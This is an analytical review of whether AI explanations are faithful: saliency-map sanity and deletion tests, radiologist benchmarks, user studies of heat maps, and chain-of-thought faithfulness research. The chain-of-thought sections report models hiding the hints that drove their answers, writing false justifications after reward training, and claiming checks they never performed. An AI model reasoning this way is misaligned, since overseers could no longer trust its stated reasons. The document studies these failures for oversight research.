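A network stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers it multiplies its inputs by. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map of what the network learned should change if someone replaces those weights with random numbers.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes a test that starts with a saliency map from a trained network. The test randomises the weights of the layer nearest the answer, then those of each layer below it in turn, until no learned weights remain. It makes a new map after each step and compares it with the original. This took 17 stages in Inception v3, a classifier of everyday photographs. By the end the network's answers are worthless, so a map that still looks the same cannot have shown what the network had learned.

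Guided Backpropagation failed this test because its maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers scrambled. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map to get finer detail, failed too. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, although Grad-CAM's result depends on the measure of similarity. On one measure of visual structure, its maps of the photographs stayed about as close to the original maps as Guided Backpropagation's did.

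Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank, gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of scrambling, but the signs, which distinguish pixels that raised the score from pixels that lowered it, lost all correlation with the original almost at once. The outline survives because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, so a black background stays at zero and the bird remains visible even if the gradients are pure noise.

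Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images, but it does no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the answer. The researchers argue that if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, those explanations had never shown how scans relate to diagnoses.

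They then compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces sharp boundaries in a picture and involves no trained model. The two looked strikingly alike. A viewer who sees the right object outlined in a map may think the outline shows what the model used, when it comes from the photograph.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned the test itself because its images mostly showed a single centred object. Even an untrained network responds more to the object than to an empty background, so the maps before and after scrambling might look alike because both are accurate. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each input was two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an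 untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. On such tasks it did as well as plain gradients.

Guided Backpropagation fails the scrambling test, but Binder, Weber and colleagues (*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, 2022) found that it clearly beat plain gradients when they covered parts of an image and measured the effect on the model's answer. This fits the study by Kares and colleagues, in which Guided Backpropagation scored best on mathematical metrics. Binder and colleagues give two reasons why the scrambling and covering tests produce conflicting results.

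One is that the test rewards noise. A common measure of similarity between two maps, A and B, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of a patch in each map, σ_AB is the covariance between them and C is a constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and the factor is very small. The test then records a large change, which counts as a pass, although neither map contains any information. Plain gradients are noisy, and this may account for part of their good score.

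The other reason is that scrambling the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after the scrambling. This defends Guided Backpropagation well in the early stages of the test, but less well at the last stage, when every learned layer has been scrambled and the map is still the same.

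The dispute matters for medical images. Chest X-rays show the same organs in roughly the same places, so they may be more like the centred photographs than Yona and Greenfeld's mixed pairs. If so, a method that mostly traces edges would outline the ribs and heart regardless of what the network had learned.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) revisits the scrambling test with newer tools. It compares two networks' finished maps and also the calculations that run backwards through the networks to produce them. Comparing the calculations could distinguish a trained network from a scrambled one even where their maps looked alike. An overseer can therefore be shown nearly the same map by two quite different calculations.

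### Deleting what the map highlights

A more direct test removes the parts of the image that a map ranks highest. If the map is faithful, the model's confidence should fall faster than it would with random removal. Researchers plot confidence against the share of the image deleted and take the area under the curve, which is roughly the average confidence during the deletion. A lower number is better. They often also run the test in reverse, starting from an empty image and restoring the highest-ranked parts first.

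Grad-CAM can do well on deletion tests. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) tested a model that recognises hand signs by deleting parts of each image in the order Grad-CAM ranked them. The area under the deletion curve was 0.081, against 0.211 for random deletion (lower is more faithful). Grad-CAM++, a later variant, produced sharper but less faithful maps. The model used the whole hand, so Grad-CAM's broader, less impressive maps described it better.

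How researchers delete a patch can change the result. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven kinds of map on a model that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and no lesion. The model is a transformer, which divides an image into patches and uses a step called attention to calculate how much information from the other patches to use in processing each one. The researchers painted patches black in one version of the test. In another, which they consider sounder, they blocked the model's attention to a patch and left the image unchanged.

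| Order of deletion | Black patches | Blocked attention |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no map did much better than chance. The model chose among three answers, so an average confidence near one third suggests that a few black patches made its predictions little better than guesses, wherever the patches fell. Poolpol and colleagues attribute this to the unnatural images. With blocked attention, the maps' scores differed clearly from those of random deletion and from one another. All the class-specific maps had highlighted the tumour in the example malignant scan, so a clinician could not have told by looking which were more faithful. Grad-CAM's map was the most diffuse of them and among the most faithful. The model was right on only 57% of the test scans,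 and the ranking might differ for a more accurate model.

Heat maps did much worse in another task, detecting AI-made or AI-edited pictures. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) measured their infidelity, the gap between how much a map predicts the detector's score will change when an image is disturbed and how much it actually changes. On 184 images, Integrated Gradients had an infidelity of 3.31 and a transformer version of Grad-CAM 2.14. Both predicted the changes less accurately than constant maps, which are the same for every image and scored about 1.1 to 1.2. Adding slight noise to a picture also reordered the importance of its pixels almost arbitrarily.

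Grad-CAM's success with hand signs is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on forged photographs or MRI scans. A developer would have to test it on the particular model and kind of image.

### Agreement with radiologists

Hospitals often judge a heat map by whether it highlights the diseased area. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) systematically tested seven heat map methods this way on ten findings, including fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart, and support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. Two radiologists outlined each finding on the X-rays, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree.

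The researchers scored the maps on overlap and hit rate. Overlap is the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside at least one. The hit rate is how often a map's hottest point falls inside the radiologists' outline. The two measures can disagree. In one film with fluid around the lung, the overlap was only 0.078, but the hottest point was inside the radiologists' outline.

Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods overall, but it fell well short of the second group of radiologists. Its overlap was about a quarter lower on average, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was greatest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places; for lung lesions, overlap was 76.2% lower. Grad-CAM beat the second group on two findings, including atelectasis. It located findings better when the model was more confident.

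Saporta and colleagues scored the maps only where the model had correctly detected the finding, so that the model's mistakes would not lower the maps' scores. That is a fair way to score the maps, but an overseer most needs to know what they show when the model is wrong.

These scores measure plausibility, because the radiologists marked the disease and not the parts of the image the model used. Suppose a network recognises a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful map would highlight the drain and miss the radiologists' outline, while a map that highlighted the collapsed part would match the outline but misrepresent what the model used. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) makes the same point about location tests in general, because people can mark where an object is but no such markings exist for the evidence inside a model.

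The results for support devices show how hard it is to interpret a low localization score. The model scored 0.969 at detecting these devices, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. The model may have relied on something else in the image, or Grad-CAM's grid may have been too coarse to follow a thin tube. Saporta and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the model or the saliency method causes the poor localization. A hospital whose heat maps missed the disease would face the same uncertainty, which matters because only a fault in the model would affect the diagnosis.

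### Hints that models leave out

With written reasoning, researchers can plant a cause and then look for it in the text. They ask a language model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They ask again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The result is a disclosure rate:

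disclosure rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all switched answers.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in their 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They showed that a prompt's wording could bias a model's answers without the model's explanations revealing the source of the bias. In April 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied the approach to two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Some of the hints in the prompts were innocuous, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others were in fake metadata attached to the question, or in a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

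Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. For a group of more troubling hints, including the one about unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Someone who read all of the reasoning would still have missed most of the cases where a model used a hint.

Anthropic found that chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a preference for short answers does not explain the omissions. Models also tended to disclose the hint less often on harder questions. Harder questions may produce longer reasoning, so length itself need not cause the omission. Even so, an overseer should not take long, thorough-looking reasoning as a sign that nothing is missing.

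Anthropic tried to raise disclosure by training Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, where it would need its reasoning more. Disclosure rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases. They often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer. In one example from Anthropic, a question asks what raises the risk of cancer, a hint points to fish, and the model argues at length for that answer.

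Real users seldom give a model the answer, and multiple-choice questions differ from ordinary work. Anthropic adds that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a chain of thought. On a task they could solve only by writing out the steps, they might be less able to omit what they had used. The two models are also several generations old by the end of 2026.

Newer results are more mixed. Hint studies sometimes count a hint as disclosed if it appears anywhere in the model's text, but many overseers read only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) checked the thinking text and the final answer separately in 12 open-weight reasoning models. In 55.4% of cases the hint appeared in the thinking text but not in the answer, so an overseer would see it only by reading the thinking text. In another 11.8% it appeared in neither.

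### Steps that do no work

Researchers can also interfere with the reasoning itself. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut a chain of thought short after each sentence and made the model answer at once. If the model already gives its final answer halfway through, the rest of the reasoning probably didn't affect that answer.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) ran a related test on 16 models, measuring how often the answer depends on a particular step and how often one step alone is enough to produce it. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. The paper calls such reasoning "decorative". In OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning, 74% to 88% of the steps were necessary on five of the six tasks, but only 24% were necessary on the sixth, a set of medical questions.

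A low percentage does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful. If a model has two good reasons for an answer and either would be enough, deleting one won't change the answer, even if the model used both. According to the 2023 study, reasoning may be faithful even when it is produced after the conclusion, and may not be even when it is produced before. A low percentage does show that the answer did not depend on the stated steps, so an engineer who checked each one would not have checked what the answer depended on.

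### Contradictions without a hint

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting cues in the prompts. They asked models pairs of opposite questions in separate conversations, such as whether one film came out later than another and then the reverse. The correct answer is yes to one question and no to the other.

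Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, gave one such contradiction about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, the model reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and answered no. Asked the reverse, it didn't mention hemispheres, argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered no. Each argument looks reasonable to someone who sees only that one. In 200 attempts at each question, the model answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

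The researchers tested 15 leading models, and one model without the usual training in following instructions, on 4,834 such pairs, with ten attempts at each question. They flagged a pair only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to all questions of that type had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points. The model also had to do worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean. These conditions exclude most errors due to chance and most due to ignorance.

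| Model | Flagged pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

The lowest figure represents two pairs, too few to rank the best models reliably. More reasoning did not always help. With a much larger reasoning budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was flagged slightly more often, because it invented grounds for some answers it had previously declined to give.

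If a model contradicts itself when a question is reworded, it may have recalled different facts rather than built a justification around a preferred answer. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that they have not ruled this out. For a typical model, the facts changed but the type of argument did not in roughly half of the flagged pairs. In about 18%, the model cited the same facts but changed the argument, which faulty recall cannot explain. The researchers could also partly predict the bias from the model's internal state before the reasoning began.

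Researchers also found illogical shortcuts in correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, tried a single example for one case, then claimed that "careful examination" had excluded all the remaining cases, though it had written no such examination. When the researchers showed the strongest models their own faulty steps in a new conversation, the models classed them as clearly illogical. Reasoning models took such shortcuts less often than other models from the same developers.

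#### Why 0.04% and 75% can both be true

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not mention the hint in 75% of Anthropic's cases but contradicted itself in only 0.04% of Arcuschin and colleagues' pairs. The figures are compatible because they have different denominators. Anthropic counted only answers that a hint had changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair, including the great majority in which the model knew the facts and no bias had an effect.

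Suppose a hidden preference for "yes" determines the answers in ten of the 4,834 pairs, and the model's reasoning never mentions it. The contradiction rate would be 0.2%, but the disclosure rate, which Anthropic measures as a share of the cases where the hidden cause operated, would be zero.

The reversed questions also reveal only influences that make the model contradict itself. If a model gets both questions right, the researchers cannot flag the pair, even if its stated reasoning played no part in reaching the answers. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of open-weight reasoning models, likewise distinguishes faithfulness about planted hints from faithfulness in ordinary use. An overseer should not read 0.04% as the chance that a given explanation is unfaithful, and should read 75% that way only if they already know that something improper influenced the answer.

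### The reply from monitoring

People who monitor AI systems for misconduct still have reason to read the models' reasoning, even if they accept all these results. If a model writes that it used a leaked answer, that is strong evidence that it did, even if it usually leaves such things out. Anthropic says researchers can use chains of thought to find undesirable behaviour that a model's final output does not mention, and that its own results do not make monitoring "entirely ineffective".

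Monitoring helps more when overseers can check more outputs. If a model discloses that it used a leaked answer 25% of the time, and it uses one on ten occasions, the chance that at least one chain of thought reveals this is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. At the 2% disclosure rate of the reward experiment, the chance is 18%. Both figures assume that disclosures are independent, which is optimistic because a model that omits one hint may omit all hints of that kind.

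Someone who must approve a single answer gains much less. Suppose this overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer came from a leak. If the reasoning mentions no leak, and the model discloses leaks a quarter of the time, the chance falls only to

(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8) ≈ 16%.

Arcuschin and colleagues similarly conclude that chains of thought are better suited to discounting unreliable outputs than to certifying that an output is correct.

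### How to settle whether an explanation is faithful

Poolpol and colleagues define a faithful map as one that identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Testing an explanation against this definition requires two experiments. Changing what the explanation cites should change the output, and changing anything else should not.

Suppose an engineer tests the X-ray system that responds to a label printed by a portable scanner but whose explanation cites a shadow in the right lung. When the engineer removes the shadow from the image, the pneumonia score drops from 0.90 to 0.88. When the engineer restores the shadow and erases the label, the score drops to 0.30. The explanation is unfaithful because the score depends far more on the label than on the shadow, whether or not a radiologist would see the shadow as a sign of pneumonia.

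The first experiment is fairly easy to run, but the second could continue indefinitely because an explanation leaves out almost everything. The engineer also has to think of the label before testing it. Combinations of causes make testing harder, and a clumsy deletion can itself disturb the model, as the black patches did on the breast scans. For written reasoning, Arcuschin and colleagues note that consistent behaviour is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it, since a model could behave entirely consistently with its reasoning and still calculate the answer in some other way.

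Experimenters can avoid part of the problem by planting a cause themselves, because they then know the truth in advance. Yona and Greenfeld knew that only the espresso counted, and Anthropic knew which hint it had inserted. A developer could train a copy of an X-ray model to depend on a scanner label, then check whether the explanations show it. This would test how well the explanation method detects labels, but not whether it would detect a cause nobody had thought to plant.

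Some developers try to build the explanation into the model. *MedicalPatchNet*, for example, describes a chest X-ray classifier that works on patches of the image. If a model scored every patch separately and simply added the scores, a map of those scores would show exactly how much each patch contributed. The map would still not show why a patch scored highly, and a radiologist seeing a bright patch over the lung might assume the wrong reason. The developers test their maps and Grad-CAM's against the same radiologists' outlines that Saporta and colleagues used, which measures how well the maps mark the diseased area.

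A radiologist with a queue of films shouldn't have to run these experiments. A developer or hospital could run them beforehand for each version of a model and tell overseers how often that kind of explanation passed both. For an individual case, the software could automatically erase the region cited in the explanation and display the new score beside the old one. If the pneumonia score barely moved, the radiologist would know that it did not depend much on the shadow.

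## Do saliency maps help people judge a model's answer?

A saliency map can correctly show which parts of an image affected a model's answer and still leave an overseer unable to tell whether the answer is right. Researchers have tested whether maps help people make that judgment, using faces, dogs, hotel rooms and factory products. In most of these experiments, people who saw a map were little or no more accurate than people who saw only the model's prediction, and even a badly wrong map sometimes did no measurable harm. The main exception is a factory inspection task, where the hard part is finding a small defect and a map shows where one might be.

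### Guessing ages from faces

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, recruited 1,058 people online to guess ages from photographs of faces. They chose this task because people and models are both fairly good at it and often disagree. They randomly assigned each participant to one of 13 conditions, with about 80 people in each. One group guessed without help, and another saw the model's guess.

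Three more groups saw the same guess with a saliency map, and only the map differed between groups. The first map came from the model itself and mostly marked the eyes, the mouth and lines on the face. The second map often marked the background. It came from a faulty model that Chu and colleagues had trained on photographs whose background brightness changed with the person's age. The third was a set of random blobs near the edge of the picture. This design let the researchers test bad maps without also giving people bad predictions.

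| Condition | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 10.0 |
| Model alone | 8.5 |
| Prediction only | 8.4 |
| Prediction and the model's own map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and the faulty model's map | 8.5 |
| Prediction and a random map | 8.7 |

Seeing the prediction clearly helped. The maps ranked in the expected order, but no map differed from another, or from the prediction alone, by a statistically significant amount. Another group saw no map but learned that the AI was called Pat and, like every teammate, wasn't perfect. Their average error was also 8.0 years.

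Chu and colleagues also measured how close people's guesses came to the model's, which they call trust but is a measure of reliance. Compared with showing only the model's prediction, adding the model's own map moved people's guesses 0.4 years closer to the model's, and adding each of the bad maps moved them 0.5 years further away. These differences weren't significant either, but the trial doesn't rule out a moderate effect. For the random map, the plausible range ran from 0.3 years closer to 1.5 years further away.

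People who saw the random maps still rated them 4.71 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.37 for the model's own maps. Some noticed that the highlights were in absurd places. One participant wrote that the AI had done a poor job of recognising faces, but went along with it because the ages sounded mostly correct, even though the maps were supposed to help people judge whether the ages were right.

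Predictions also misled people. When the person was accurate and the model was not, seeing the prediction added about 1.1 years to the person's error, and adding the model's own map did not change that figure. A map of wrinkles may be a poor aid for this task anyway, because most people already know that wrinkles matter and the map doesn't show how many years to add for them.

### Checking labels on everyday objects and dogs

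Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave 320 people a task closer to an overseer's. Participants saw a photograph, the label a model had given it and the model's confidence as a percentage, then judged whether the label was right. Some saw only this information, while others also saw either a heat map or three similar training images with the predicted label. Half of the participants judged photographs from ImageNet, a large collection that includes many everyday objects, and half judged photographs of dogs labeled by breed.

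On ImageNet, people were right 72.4% of the time with the confidence score alone, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 76.1% with the example images. On dogs, they were right 61.7% of the time with the confidence score alone, 60.6% with Grad-CAM and 57.2% with the example images. Grad-CAM made no significant difference in either task. People did significantly better with the example images than with Grad-CAM on ImageNet, but significantly worse with the example images than with the confidence score alone on dogs.

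Example images help people spot a mistake when the wrong label names something that looks different from what is in the photograph. The model labelled one bee-eater as a lorikeet, and the examples showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. The model also confused similar dog breeds, such as the Eskimo dog and the malamute. Pictures of the wrong breed resembled the dog in the photograph, and people who weren't dog experts took the resemblance as confirmation that the label was right.

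A third of the images in these totals had tiny alterations meant to fool the model. For the unaltered photographs, Nguyen and colleagues report results for right and wrong labels separately. One of their heat maps, the object outline, came from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture without access to the model being explained.

| Shown with the label | ImageNet: right labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels rejected | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected |
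|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Score and Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Score and object outline | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| Score and example images | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

On ImageNet, the examples helped people judge both correct and incorrect labels. On dog images, they made people more likely to accept any label. People accepted 4.4 percentage points more of the correct labels and rejected 8.7 points fewer of the incorrect ones. At those rates, examples improve people's overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 66% of the time, and in the experiment it was right on a third of the images.

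The model does better than that on ordinary dog photographs. When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results to match how often each kind of photograph occurs in practice, people with example images scored highest on dogs, at 82.9%. The model alone, with a fixed confidence threshold for accepting its labels, scored 81.1%, and people with only a confidence score or a heat map scored lower. The reversal therefore depended partly on how many errors the experimenters showed people. But at every level of difficulty, people with examples rejected fewer wrong dog labels than people with the score alone.

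Reweighting also makes heat maps look better on ImageNet. The model alone scored 80.8%, people who saw its confidence score reached 84.8%, and people who also had a heat map reached up to 88.8%. This favours heat maps, but the gain seems to come mostly from people accepting more of the right labels. On easy photographs, people with Grad-CAM accepted 98.0% of right labels, against 92.2% with the confidence score alone, but their rejection rate for wrong labels was about one percentage point lower. The object outlines, which contain no information about the model's reasons, also raised the estimate.

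On dog images, the outlines led people to reject more wrong labels than any other aid did. Nguyen and colleagues think this happened because the outlines covered the dog's whole body, or even irrelevant areas, and looked so poor that people distrusted the AI. Grad-CAM often marked the dog's face, which looked persuasive even when the breed was wrong.

### What 68 studies found

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. Of the 47 that compared maps with no explanation, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. These numbers add up to more than 47 because a single study could find, say, a benefit on one kind of image and harm on another. The results are mixed, and these counts don't measure how large the effects were.

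Much of the variation in results comes from differences in the task. Müller separates tasks in which people judge the AI, such as predicting its answer or finding its biases, from tasks in which people judge the image. Saliency maps were most consistently useful for finding biases, such as a classifier's reliance on the background. They did not help people understand why a model confused two similar species of fox, since the model could be using the right part of the animal and still get the species wrong.

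When people had to classify the images themselves, maps rarely helped, whether the images were easy or hard. The few successes mostly came from comparisons with random guessing, a very weak baseline. Maps did help people learn to tell similar categories apart when used as feedback during training. In a study of chess puzzles, one kind of map helped experienced players choose moves, while two other kinds worsened their choices. Müller's explanation is that a map shows where something is but not what it means, so it helps only when location is the missing information.

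The maps' usefulness also depended on whether the AI was right. People judging the AI benefited mostly when it was wrong, because a strange highlight revealed the fault. Maps helped people judge the image only when the AI was right, because a correct highlight directs attention to useful evidence, while a highlight that accompanies a wrong answer can direct it to evidence for the error. Overseers have to judge both the AI and the image at once. Based on the review, they have little reason to expect maps to help with wrong answers unless the error comes from something visibly out of place.

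Müller concludes that the choice of mapping method had surprisingly little effect, and the journal version, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), adds that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results. The explanation method changed the results in more studies than the AI's accuracy did (52.9% against 20.6%), but experimenters had far more chances to find an effect of method, because they varied it in 79.4% of the studies and listed accuracy as a factor in only 13.2%. Most of the largest differences between methods came from an artificial task in which people saw only the highlighted fragments of an image. In several studies with more ordinary tasks, performance hardly changed even when experimenters deliberately distorted the maps.

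This is still a judgement about varied experiments with no common measure of effect size. Only 52.9% of the studies reported statistical tests, and fewer than one in ten used experts in the subject of the images. Bad maps can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people had to predict a classifier's answers. They did worse with maps that marked whatever was eye-catching in the picture, regardless of the classifier, than with no map. Unlike the people guessing ages, they had to work out what the classifier was doing, which the maps misrepresented.

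### Matching hotels and finding defects

*Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching* (Wazzan, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested saliency maps in TraffickCam, a search engine that helps analysts fighting human trafficking identify hotel rooms from photographs, such as those in online advertisements. TraffickCam returns similar rooms from a large database, and the analyst decides which ones match. The researchers recruited 54 people on a university campus and randomly gave some of them a button that showed which regions made two photographs similar.

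Participants scored 1 for putting the right hotel first in their list, a half for putting it second, and so on down to 0 for leaving it out. On the two hard searches, people with maps averaged 0.69 and people without them 0.63, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nearly everyone solved the two easy searches. Maps did not significantly affect how long people took or how confident they were in their answers.

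The experiment is too small to rule out a useful effect. The researchers also dropped seven people who had the button but never pressed it, which left 19 participants with maps and 26 without. People who ignore a map may differ from people who use it, so dropping them from only one group makes the groups less comparable. It also hides the practical result that about a quarter of the people offered an explanation never looked at one.

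The strongest positive result comes from a Siemens electronics factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), factory workers inspected pictures of products for missing, wrong or faulty components. Each worker judged 200 pictures, for 9,600 judgements in all. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless product for comparison and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. The study compared this usual prediction-only condition with one in which workers also saw a heat map of where a defect might be.

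| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective products detected | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Right AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a worker's accuracy on defective products and on faultless ones. Workers who saw saliency maps followed the AI more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. Explanations should have this effect but seldom do. Both groups took about five seconds per picture. The participants were ordinary factory staff doing a task modelled on their real job, so this result deserves more weight than those of most experiments with online volunteers.

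The task suits a map unusually well because a worker can compare the highlighted spot with the same spot on the faultless product and see whether a component is missing. Fok and Weld's theory predicts that the map will help here, since it makes the answer much easier to check. A worker can't check an age or a dog's breed by comparing a single spot in this way.

The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, and workers using the maps did 0.7 points better, so much of the maps' benefit came from stopping workers from making a good system worse. Senoner and colleagues didn't test a misleading map or a plain box around the suspected defect, so their experiment doesn't show whether workers learned anything about the AI's reasoning or just where to look. Müller describes a separate quality-control experiment with simulated maps, in which highlights in the wrong place made people perform worse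 than with no explanation. When people rely on a map to know where to look, its errors matter much more than they did in the age-guessing trial.

### Do maps raise trust?

The common claim that saliency maps increase trust can mean that people say they trust the AI more, follow it more often, or perform better with it. A map can have any one of these effects without the others.

Developers have long measured reported trust by asking people which map they prefer. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) showed 13 people maps from its own method and from the older Grad-CAM, and asked which inspired more trust in the model. The Grad-CAM++ maps got about twice as many votes, but they were less faithful than Grad-CAM's in the sign-language test described earlier. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students rate how far they agreed with the sentence "Based on this explanation, I trust the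 model's classification." Such comparisons can rank maps by appeal, but they can't show that seeing a map raises trust without a condition in which people see only the prediction.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence that people like explanations. It tested four kinds of visual explanation, two of them heat maps, on nearly 1,000 people. Participants preferred a model with explanations, and would switch to one without them only if it was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate. They also found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When shown four predictions with explanations, they picked the right one only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The explanations carried some information about which answer was right, but much less than people's liking for them would suggest.

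People can also rate an improved saliency map more highly without making better decisions. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022) corrected maps distorted by image blur. When the blur was strong, people rated the corrected maps as more truthful but were no better at judging the model's labels.

Saliency maps don't always raise reported trust. Kares and colleagues found no difference in trust between three kinds of map. In the hotel experiment, people who knew more about image search reported less confidence in their own answers if they had maps (a median of 3 out of 5, against 4 without), though they were no less accurate. This measure was of self-confidence, not trust in the AI, and the result was one of many comparisons in a small sample, but it suggests that an explanation can raise doubts.

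The evidence that saliency maps make people rely more on a model is mixed. Chu and colleagues found no significant change in reliance. In the dog experiment, Nguyen and colleagues found that people accepted 66.7% of labels with the confidence score alone, 69.1% with Grad-CAM and 73.3% with a narrower heat map, but 62.7% with the object outlines. Müller cites several other studies in which maps made people agree with the AI more without making them more accurate. In one, by Cau and colleagues, people with maps agreed more with predictions the AI was unsure of and less with those it was confident in.

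Early work by Selvaraju and colleagues offered some hope that saliency maps would help people trust the models that deserved it. People who saw Guided Grad-CAM maps rated the more reliable of two models as clearly more reliable. But comparing two models is different from judging one answer, and Guided Grad-CAM later failed the scrambling test.

In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) directly examined the link between trust and accuracy, using highlighted text instead of images. Among 136 participants, those who placed more trust in the AI tended to perform worse. The AI was wrong half the time, so people who trusted it more were bound to make more mistakes. With a very accurate AI, the relationship could reverse. A trust rating therefore means little unless the reader also knows how often the AI was right.

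### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would give people who do the job the same AI answer and randomly assign them to see no map, the model's real map, a misplaced map that looks equally professional, or a plain box around the relevant area. If people judged the answer no better with the real map than with the misplaced one, the map's content would not be helping them. If they did no better with the real map than with the box, any benefit would come from being shown where to look rather than from learning the model's reasons. Running the experiment on one task where location matters and another where it doesn't would test Müller's explanation.

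Researchers have used several parts of this design. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied the overlap between heat maps on time-series plots and the region a simulated AI had used, in four steps from 100% down to 55%, and tested whether people could predict the AI's answers. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), a study of models that explain a label through recognisable features, included people without AI help and people who saw only the label, and measured trust on a separate scale. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recorded people's answers before the AI's prediction, after the prediction and after the explanation, which separates the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation.

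The hardest requirement is enough wrong answers. Suppose a map lowers the share of wrong answers that overseers reject from 50% to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group must judge about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 384

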